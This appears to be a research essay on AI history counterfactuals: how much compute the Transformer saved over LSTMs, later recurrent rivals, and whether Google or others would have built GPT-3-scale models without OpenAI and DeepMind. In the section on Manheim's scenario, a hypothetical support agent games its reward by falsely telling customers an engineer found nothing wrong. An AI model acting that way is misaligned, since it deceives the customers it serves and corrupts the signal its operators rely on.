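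In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the current-style Transformer to reach an error of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to compute budgets typical of 2017 and got a roughly 77-fold gain. Earlier estimates for the same change were 60-fold in one study and 20- to 50-fold in another.

The refinements since 2017, by contrast, hardly altered the slope. Undoing all four at once reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33, whereas multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than in the Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. The same caution applies to the LSTM, because developers spent the years after 2017 fitting their training methods to Transformers. Without Transformers,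 they would have fitted those methods to something else.

### From 77 to 3,360

By 2023 typical compute budgets had grown to about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their lines to that level and, by multiplying three factors, estimated that the methods of 2023 were 3,360 times as efficient as an LSTM.

| Change | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of the total |
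|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with network and data balanced by OpenAI's 2020 rule | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Rebalancing by DeepMind's Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the smaller refinements | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The gains multiply, so their shares can be compared by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. A base-10 logarithm counts tenfold steps, so a 100-fold gain is two steps. The whole improvement is 3.53 steps, of which the Transformer contributed 2.55 and the rebalancing 0.57, or 88% together.

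These are also the two changes whose benefit depends on scale, so a small laboratory gained far less from them than a large one. The Transformer's advantage had reached 352 by 2023 partly because other people kept paying for bigger training runs.

At GPT-3's budget the formulas give about the same factor, roughly 350, because OpenAI balanced network size and text poorly, which cancelled out the Transformer's gain from the larger scale. An LSTM as good as GPT-3 would then have needed about 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than five times the estimate for GPT-4. Cottier put the compute for GPT-3's final training run at $12 million, so the LSTM's run would have cost around $4 billion. No company would have paid that in 2020. If the LSTM was the only alternative, Branwen's story holds up well.

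The delay looks shorter once growth in compute budgets is taken into account. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, it takes about three years to make up a 77-fold gap in compute and about four to make up a 352-fold gap. But budgets grew that fast because the results justified them, and investors probably would not have kept paying for a method that improved less with added compute.

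### How far to trust the estimate

The networks were tiny. The largest had less than half the parameters of the base model that Google trained for translation in 2017. An error of 4.4 means that the network typically gave the right token a probability of a little over 1%, far too low to produce readable text. The figures for 2023 are extrapolations to about 100,000 times the compute used in the experiments.

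Small errors in the slopes produce large errors in the total over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% either way, while keeping the curves fixed at 10<sup>16</sup> operations, the total, originally 3,360, ranged from 485 to 35,860. The Transformer and the rebalancing accounted for most of the gain throughout that range, so the ranking of causes is much more certain than their sizes.

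The LSTM may also have been less well tuned than the Transformer. Researchers took years to learn to scale Transformers properly, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They say better settings might narrow the gap or change the slope.

Two features of the experiment, however, probably led it to understate the Transformer's advantage. The training passages were only 128 tokens long, and Kaplan and colleagues had found LSTMs weakest on the later parts of long passages. The experiment also counted operations rather than time. LSTMs leave much of a chip idle, so the gap in chip hours would have been wider than the gap in operations.

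When imagining history without the Transformer, the choice of architecture to compare it with matters more than any of this. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain LSTM without attention, of a kind available in 2012. By 2017 the best translation systems had attention, and Facebook's used no recurrence. The factor of 77 therefore includes some of the progress that others had already made before the Transformer. A more useful experiment would scale up the best designs of May 2017 on modern text, but nobody seems to have run it.

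The Transformer's saving in compute depends on which rival it is compared with. In the 2017 German translation results, the saving ranges from nothing to a factor of about 23 across pairings of Transformer and Facebook systems.

Gundlach and colleagues point out that measured efficiency growth depends on the reference model. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but shows a constant twofold gain when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Christiano and Branwen were partly arguing about which reference to use.

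### Would someone else have found it?

*You Could've Invented Transformers*, an essay published on Branwen's website, sketches how a student could arrive at the design in easy steps. The student starts by counting which words follow which, then gives each word a vector, so that what the model learns about "king" also helps with "queen". Next, the student slides a small network along the text so that it can recognise the same pattern anywhere. Distant words can still influence each other only through many layers, so the student lets every position mix with every other, first with fixed weights and then with weights that depend on the words themselves. This last step is attention, which the essay calls the trickiest.

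The essay acknowledges that this history was invented for teaching and that the real discovery took a huge amount of trial and error. Some steps in the invented history came later than the Transformer, such as the fixed-weight version, which Google researchers published in 2021. But the trickiest step had been public since 2014, and other groups had published most of the other parts by the spring of 2017. Someone still had to put the pieces together and make them work, and several well-funded teams were competing on the same translation benchmark. Christiano expects gaps to fill quickly in that situation.

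Making them work was not easy, though. By Uszkoreit's account, Google's attention network was no better than LSTMs until Noam Shazeer joined. A rival team with a half-working version might have dropped it, especially if the team already had a good convolutional network. The Transformer's advantage also grows with scale, so a group that tested only small models would have seen less reason to persist.

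If Google's paper had been the only thing missing, a similar network would probably have appeared within a year or two, most likely from Facebook, another team at Google or a university. If nobody had dropped recurrence and convolution, the field would have had to rely on attention added to older networks. Progress would surely have been slower, but nobody has measured by how much. In both cases, the likeliest replacements, apart from DeepMind's ByteNet, came from the same kind of organisation as the original.

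### Rivals since 2017

Recurrent networks have since come back, but their return does not prove that the Transformer was replaceable. The new ones avoid the old speed problem by simplifying how the memory changes. Suppose the memory at each step is half the previous memory plus a new number, and the numbers are 8, 4, 2 and 6. Working in order, the memory goes 8, 8, 6, 9. A chip can also process the two pairs at the same time. The first pair gives half of 8 plus 4, which is 8, and the second gives half of 2 plus 6, which is 7. The first result is two steps older, so it counts for a quarter, and a quarter of 8, plus 7, is again 9. This way, a thousand tokens take about ten rounds instead of a thousand steps. An LSTM cannot use this shortcut because its gates depend on the previous state in a more complicated way.

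| Design | First published | Makers | How it carries information forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV | 2023 | Bo Peng and open-source volunteers | Weighted averages of earlier tokens that fade at learned rates |
| Mamba | 2023 | Albert Gu at Carnegie Mellon and Tri Dao at Princeton | A fixed-size memory; each token affects how much the network stores and forgets |
| Griffin | 2024 | Google DeepMind | A gated memory, with attention to nearby tokens |
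| Jamba | 2024 | AI21 Labs | Seven Mamba layers for every attention layer |
| xLSTM | 2024 | Sepp Hochreiter's group in Linz | An LSTM with new gates and a larger memory |

None of the five came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

By 2025 and 2026 the most common form in large models was the hybrid, which mixes recurrent layers with attention layers. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia all released hybrid models, as did Moonshot with Kimi K3. But the Chinese company MiniMax used a form of linear attention in its M1 model and went back to full attention in M2 a few months later.

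These models refute the strongest version of Branwen's claim, his doubt that anyone could train a recurrent network the size of GPT-3. RWKV reached 14 billion parameters in 2023, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, though it uses attention in about a quarter of its layers. Recurrent networks can evidently make use of a great deal of compute.

Later alternatives to the Transformer are much weaker evidence about what would have happened in 2018 without it. Their designers started from a working Transformer and replaced one part, keeping its residual connections, normalisation and feed-forward layers, as well as the datasets and software built for training Transformers. Hochreiter's group set out to learn how far LSTMs could go with techniques from modern language models, some of which would not have existed without the Transformer. Branwen made the same point in 2021 about networks that did well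 with neither recurrence nor attention, which researchers had found by removing parts of a Transformer to see which were necessary.

Work on the newer designs also had a clear goal and funding because of the Transformer. By 2023 researchers knew that a network trained on trillions of tokens would be worth the money, and that they needed to solve the problem of how much memory long texts required. Without the Transformer, a researcher in 2018 would have known neither.

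Recurrent designs also took about six years to become serious competitors. Good alternatives may be hard to find, or few people may have looked for them because the Transformer worked and chips and software increasingly suited it. The dates alone are consistent with both explanations.

Better evidence comes from designs developed independently of the Transformer. In November 2016, seven months before Google's paper, researchers at Salesforce published the quasi-recurrent network, which did most of its computation in parallel and only a very simple step in sequence. It ran many times faster than an LSTM and performed about as well. This network and Facebook's convolutional translator show that other methods were close to solving the speed problem. It is unknown whether either design would have kept improving at a thousand times the size, because after June 2017 most of the people who might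 have tried it were training Transformers.

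## What would have happened without OpenAI and DeepMind

If Google had never published the Transformer, another company or a university would probably have come up with something similar. It is harder to say whether anyone would have paid to make it very large without OpenAI and DeepMind. People often answer that AI was coming anyway, as one of OpenAI's founders did before the company existed.

### Altman's email to Musk

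On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would try to hire many of the fifty or so best researchers. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would get start-up-style pay if the project worked. Musk answered the same night that this was "probably worth a conversation".

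The exchange became public through Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints it. A month after the exchange, Altman proposed that the laboratory create the first general AI and use it "for individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest version of the future. He also had a letter about regulation ready, but suggested waiting to release it until the laboratory was under way. Musk replied "Agree on all", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. OpenAI published more emails in March and December 2024, as the compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* records. The record is partial, because opponents in a lawsuit chose much of this material.

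Altman's email was about whether AI would arrive, not when. Even an invention that is certain to come can come five years later without a particular company. His plan also implied that AI would arrive earlier, because if a laboratory reaches a result before Google would have, the world gets that result sooner by the length of that lead.

The emails are also evidence that OpenAI might not have existed without DeepMind. Google already owned DeepMind when Altman wrote. In September 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever reminded Musk of his fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and said they shared it. Without DeepMind, Musk might have feared Google Brain instead, but he would have had less reason to.

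### The argument in four premises

Altman used the inevitability of AI as a reason to start a laboratory. Others use it to argue that starting the laboratories did little harm, because the outcome was overdetermined. Written out, their argument has four premises:

1. Organisations without a safety mission produced the main ideas behind large language models.
2. By 2020 at least one of them had the chips, money and engineers to train a model like GPT-3.
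3. One of them would soon have chosen to do so without OpenAI's or DeepMind's example.
4. After that, AI would have advanced about as fast as it did.

If all four are true, OpenAI and DeepMind changed who built today's AI but hardly changed when it arrived.

### Where the ideas came from

The Transformer, BERT and T5 all came from Google, so the first premise is well supported. Hassabis went further, saying in February 2026 that something like 90% of the modern AI industry rests on work by Google Brain and the original DeepMind (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). He runs the laboratory that Google formed from those two groups, and his figure is an impression. Google and DeepMind together introduced 16 of the 26 techniques in the 2023 tally, or about 62%. His claim also groups DeepMind with Google, which only the narrow count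 of safety-motivated laboratories allows.

The main exception is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI and DeepMind developed together for safety reasons and which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT. Without the two laboratories, somebody else would have had to find a way to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Academic researchers had already worked on learning from people's preferences, so another group could have come up with the idea, but nobody knows how soon one would have tried it on a large language model.

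### Who could afford it

Before GPT-3, Nvidia and Microsoft held the record for model parameters, and Google led in training compute. According to Rethink Priorities' summary of Cottier's study, the engineering, data and computing power needed for a model like GPT-3 were well within the reach of Google and DeepMind.

GPT-3's final training run cost an estimated $12 million, a small amount for a company of Google's size. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has said that its yearly capital spending rose from $30 billion to about $180 billion. The run would have taken 0.04% of the lower figure. The second premise is the safest of the four, at least for 2020.

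### Why Google did not go first

Google's leaders have explained several times why OpenAI overtook them, and their accounts differ. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, told a Stanford audience that the company "for sure messed up" after it published the Transformer paper (Brin, 2025, *Google Origins and AI Futures*). He said Google had not taken the work very seriously, had underinvested in computing power for it, and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". He said OpenAI "ran with it", which he called a very smart insight. Brin had stepped back from daily work at Google in late 2019 and returned in 2023, so he was largely absent when OpenAI released GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and was partly describing other people's decisions.

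Pichai was in charge of Google throughout, and his account is more favorable to the company. In an April 2026 podcast, he called the usual story "a bit misunderstood", as reported in PPC Land's article *Sundar Pichai's candid take on AI search, latency and Google's $180bn bet*. He said Google's researchers had developed the Transformer to solve product problems such as translation, and the company used it in Search through BERT and a successor, MUM. Google also had a chatbot, LaMDA, and offered the public a limited version in May 2022. Pichai said the internal version was "a lot more toxic" and that years of measuring search results had given Google a higher standard for what it would release.

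Six months earlier, Pichai had credited OpenAI with releasing a chatbot first. According to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, he recalled that Google's own chatbot had become famous when a Google engineer decided it was sentient. StartupTalky's *Sundar Pichai Reveals* quotes him as adding that "in a different world" Google might have launched "a few months later".

Pichai and Brin were mostly explaining different decisions. Pichai's few months refer to the release of a chatbot in 2022, when Google had already trained LaMDA and PaLM. Brin was describing the years after 2017, when Google had to decide whether very large models were worth training. LaMDA and PaLM both came after GPT-3, so Google's readiness in 2022 is poor evidence of what it would have done without OpenAI's example. Meena, the chatbot Google announced four months before GPT-3, is better evidence because it shows that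 some people at Google were already spending heavily on language models, although the company would not release Meena.

Two others with first-hand knowledge also blame a lack of urgency. The Mainstream's *Demis Hassabis admits rivals scaled Google's AI breakthrough faster* reports that Hassabis acknowledged Google invented the Transformer but was slow to scale it up and sell it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sergey Brin admits Google fumbled developing AI after seminal transformer paper* (2025) reports that Altman said Google could have smashed OpenAI if it had taken the company seriously in 2023. Brin's and Hassabis's admissions are fairly credible because neither had an obvious reason to invent a failure by his own company.

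Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022) likewise attributes OpenAI's lead mainly to its willingness to pay. The study also quotes Toby Shevlane on a dispute over OpenAI's model releases. OpenAI kept the parameters private because it assumed they were the hard part to copy. Some researchers who were worried about AI risk replied that the GPT-3 paper was the dangerous part, because it showed everyone how much could be gained from scale.

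A rival might have had a similar model ready and held it back once GPT-3 appeared, to avoid being seen as second. Cottier thought this was less than 50% likely. Such a rival would probably have improved its model and published within six months, but nobody did.

Without OpenAI, its researchers would also have worked elsewhere. Brin noted that "our people like Ilya" had left Google to do the work there. If Sutskever had stayed, Google would have kept one of the strongest believers in scale and given him more chips than OpenAI could. He might still have failed to persuade the company. Noam Shazeer proposed a giant Transformer to Google's executives in 2017 and left in frustration four years later.

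The third premise is therefore the weakest of those about the years up to 2020. Google would very probably have trained a model like GPT-3 eventually, but its leaders' accounts give little reason to think it would have done so soon.

### Compute and insight

The effect of a late start also depends on what limits AI progress. In a compute-limited world, researchers already have the ideas they need and make progress as computing power becomes cheap enough to use them. In an insight-limited world, computing power is plentiful, but researchers must find new ideas in sequence because each one leads to the next. Real AI progress needs both, and more of one can partly make up for a lack of the other.

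Suppose that without OpenAI the first model like GPT-3 would have come 18 months later, at the end of 2021 instead of the middle of 2020. Suppose also, for illustration, that AI matches the best human researchers in the middle of 2030. If compute limits progress, that second date would not move, because it depends on the price of chips. People would then have eight and a half years to study large language models before the more powerful systems arrived, instead of ten. If insight limits progress, the second date would slip to the end of 2031 along with every other later step, and people would still have ten years.

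If compute alone limited progress, OpenAI gave everyone an earlier warning without bringing dangerous systems any closer. If insight alone limited progress, OpenAI brought those systems 18 months closer and gave nobody extra time to study the systems that preceded them.

People who worry about AI argued over this in online forums in 2023. One participant thought AI progress was closer to being limited by new insights, and guessed that something like ChatGPT would have arrived roughly three to seven years later if OpenAI had not scaled up GPT-2 and trained its models on human preferences. Another thought that Google and others were only about six months from releasing their own chatbots. These guesses conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about a world without OpenAI's whole line of research, while the second is mostly about a world without its product launches.

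A third participant doubted that a delay would have been worth much. Before large language models existed, alignment researchers often pictured an AI as something like a very literal computer program, and much of their work turned out not to fit language models. On this view, extra years without those models would have been largely wasted. This is a fair point about the value of a delay, but it doesn't change the estimate of how long the delay would have been.

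GPT-3 cost so little by Google's standards that the shortage in 2020 was of insight, specifically the judgement that a huge text predictor would be useful. Brin believes that better algorithms have contributed more to AI than larger scale has over the past decade. He compared AI with the problem of calculating the motion of many bodies under one another's gravity, where improvements in methods had far outpaced improvements in computers by the 1990s. This also suggests that progress is limited by insight. But experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the most valuable algorithmic advances, including the Transformer, help far more at large scale, so the contributions of algorithms and scale are hard to separate.

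By 2026 computing power was also short. Pichai described Google as "supply-constrained" and said memory chip makers could not expand quickly. He spends an hour a week reviewing how much computing power each team uses.

The supply of computing power also depends on what people expect from AI. Companies buy more chips when results impress them, and chip makers build factories to meet the orders. Without OpenAI's results, firms would probably have ordered fewer chips for AI, and some of the computing power available in 2026 would not exist. AI would then have developed later even if computing power was what limited its progress.

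### A timeline with three delays

Cottier estimated that others would have needed 6 months (range 1 to 18) to match GPT-3 or the scaling laws if OpenAI had published neither. The table delays later events by each of these amounts, as would happen if insight were the only limit on progress.

| Event | Actual date | 1 month later | 6 months later | 18 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper | May 2020 | June 2020 | November 2020 | November 2021 |
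| ChatGPT | November 2022 | December 2022 | May 2023 | May 2024 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | April 2023 | September 2023 | September 2024 |
| OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1 | September 2024 | October 2024 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Today's best models | December 2026 | January 2027 | June 2027 | June 2028 |

A late starter could have made up some of the delay by spending more. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so a company that started 18 months late would be behind by a factor of 4.1<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 8.3. The factor would be about 2 for a six-month delay and 1.1 for a one-month delay. A run 8.3 times the size of GPT-3's takes about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Google's PaLM, which finished training about 18 months after the GPT-3 paper, had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.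 Google could therefore have closed an 18-month gap in computing power with one large run, if it had been convinced the run was worthwhile. Its engineers would still have had to solve all at once the problems that OpenAI met over several steps.

Cottier's estimate covers the absence of two publications, with DeepMind and the rest of OpenAI still in place. That leaves GPT-2, which Nvidia copied and enlarged, and DeepMind's Gopher, the first model to beat GPT-3. Without either laboratory, the best remaining candidate is Google's own research division, which took 18 months to produce a model clearly better than GPT-3 even after reading the GPT-3 paper. If both laboratories are removed, 18 months is probably nearer the middle of the range than the top.

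### Manheim's quiet timeline

David Manheim's essay *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* imagines a longer delay that then disappears. His scenario removes much more than DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic doesn't exist either, Eliezer Yudkowsky never talks to Hassabis or Altman, leading scientists never become worried, and nobody takes human-level AI seriously outside science fiction.

In a world without OpenAI and DeepMind, Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese companies still develop Transformers. By 2021 cloud companies sell access to models somewhat better than GPT-2 as routine infrastructure, and for years they see no reason to make them much bigger. Hobbyists are the first to find that far larger models work much better, but they cannot afford to continue, and the big firms quietly adopt the idea. Scaling begins in earnest in 2025. Models the size of GPT-4 appear in 2026, about three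 years later than in our world, and cost a few million dollars each instead of a hundred million or more. In 2027 companies spend billions on models well beyond GPT-4, and by 2028 this world has mostly caught up with forecasts made in ours.

The fall in cost is plausible on past trends. Meta trained its copy of GPT-3 for about a seventh of what OpenAI had paid, roughly 27 months later. At that rate, a $100 million run would cost about $7.5 million after three years. But the trend may make the story look more plausible than it is. Part of Meta's saving came from using its chips more efficiently, which nobody can repeat indefinitely, and chips improved partly because AI companies wanted them. Manheim addresses the chip problem by having the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, license its technology to several other firms during the pandemic. Without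 that invented event, a world that ignored AI might have had too few chips for a rapid catch-up.

In Manheim's version of events, companies treat AI misbehaviour as a series of bugs. For example, a telephone company rewards an automated agent for closing complaints quickly, and the agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found nothing wrong. The company apologises and patches the fault. No one asks what a more capable system would do with a badly chosen goal until it is probably too late. Manheim concludes that without the safety-motivated laboratories, progress would likely have started later and then moved faster, with far less attention to danger.

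If he is right, the overdetermination argument fails for language models, which arrive years late, but nearly holds for the most powerful systems. In his scenario, progress is limited largely by compute, and ideas are not put to use until hardware makes them affordable. If a rich company made the discovery late, the time from discovery to very powerful AI could be even shorter. One forum participant argued that DeepMind, which had far greater resources than OpenAI, might have made that transition faster if it had been the first to build a model like GPT-3.

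A commenter on Manheim's essay expected a much smaller difference. Without Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom or anyone like them, the commenter thought, progress by 2025 would be perhaps six months to a year behind, with different people and companies in the lead. Thinking machines were already common in philosophy courses and science fiction. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had been a major cultural event, and writers such as Ray Kurzweil were projecting when computers would overtake people. Yudkowsky had introduced founders to investors, but the commenter thought this sped up something many others were already trying to do.

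Manheim replied that people who say this do not take counterfactuals seriously and treat technology as if it were predetermined. He asked whether Microsoft and Facebook, given their goals, would really have focused on large language models. He argued that useful technologies can also stall without excitement and market pressure, citing solar and nuclear power. He thought that even if companies had turned to language models at the same time, the beliefs of a laboratory's founders have a lasting effect on how it treats risk.

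The commenter and Manheim were partly answering different questions. The commenter imagined history without some writers and assumed that other ambitious laboratories would have formed in place of OpenAI and DeepMind, while Manheim assumed that none would have. The history of Google before 2020 supports Manheim's view of large companies, which mostly wanted small, fast models for products they already had. It is weaker evidence on whether a new company would have filled the gap. Another reader suggested that customers who wanted their chatbot companions to write essays or check homework might have led Replika, which sells such companions, to larger models. Replika would have needed investors willing to pay for a very large training run, and before GPT-3 there was little to show them.

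### Whether the evidence carries over to 2026

The three leading developers in 2026 are Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of them are safety-motivated on the narrow count. On the broad count, all three have roots in a safety-motivated laboratory, since Hassabis now runs Google's effort. The fourth premise depends on how much these developers add now, and we can learn little about that from the early history of the Transformer.

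Replacing a leading laboratory has become much harder. In 2021 and 2022, a start-up that had raised about $34.5 million could train a model on GPT-3's scale. Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend between $175 billion and $185 billion in 2026, mostly on computing for AI. Hassabis said in the interview Lichtenberg reported that even Google lacked the computing power for two leading projects, which was part of why it merged Google Brain with DeepMind in 2023. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as still scrambling for the kind of rich parent that DeepMind gained by selling itself to Google. Chinese developers are only months behind, but they learn from the leaders' products, and nobody knows how fast they would go with no one ahead of them.

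Google's willingness, on the other hand, is no longer in doubt. Brin was back writing code, and by the end of 2025 Google's Gemini models had pushed OpenAI into what Axios calls a "code red" effort to keep up. If OpenAI and Anthropic had closed in 2026, Google would certainly have carried on. But Hassabis calls the release of ChatGPT a wake-up call, so OpenAI is part of the reason for Google's commitment in 2026. That commitment therefore does not show that Google would have acted by itself in 2020.

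In 2020 nobody else was waiting for the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-3. Because chips are now scarce, if a laboratory closed in 2026, rivals would quickly buy its computing power and hire many of its staff. The field would probably lose less than that laboratory's share of the work, though it would also lose some of the competition that keeps the others spending.

Laboratories publish less than they used to. In 2022, Cottier was 70% confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would become more secretive about their language models, and a few months later OpenAI withheld almost all details of GPT-4. Rivals can still learn from a secretive laboratory that something is possible, as DeepSeek did from o1. But they would lose fewer ideas if such a laboratory vanished today than if OpenAI had vanished in 2020, when it published most of its methods.
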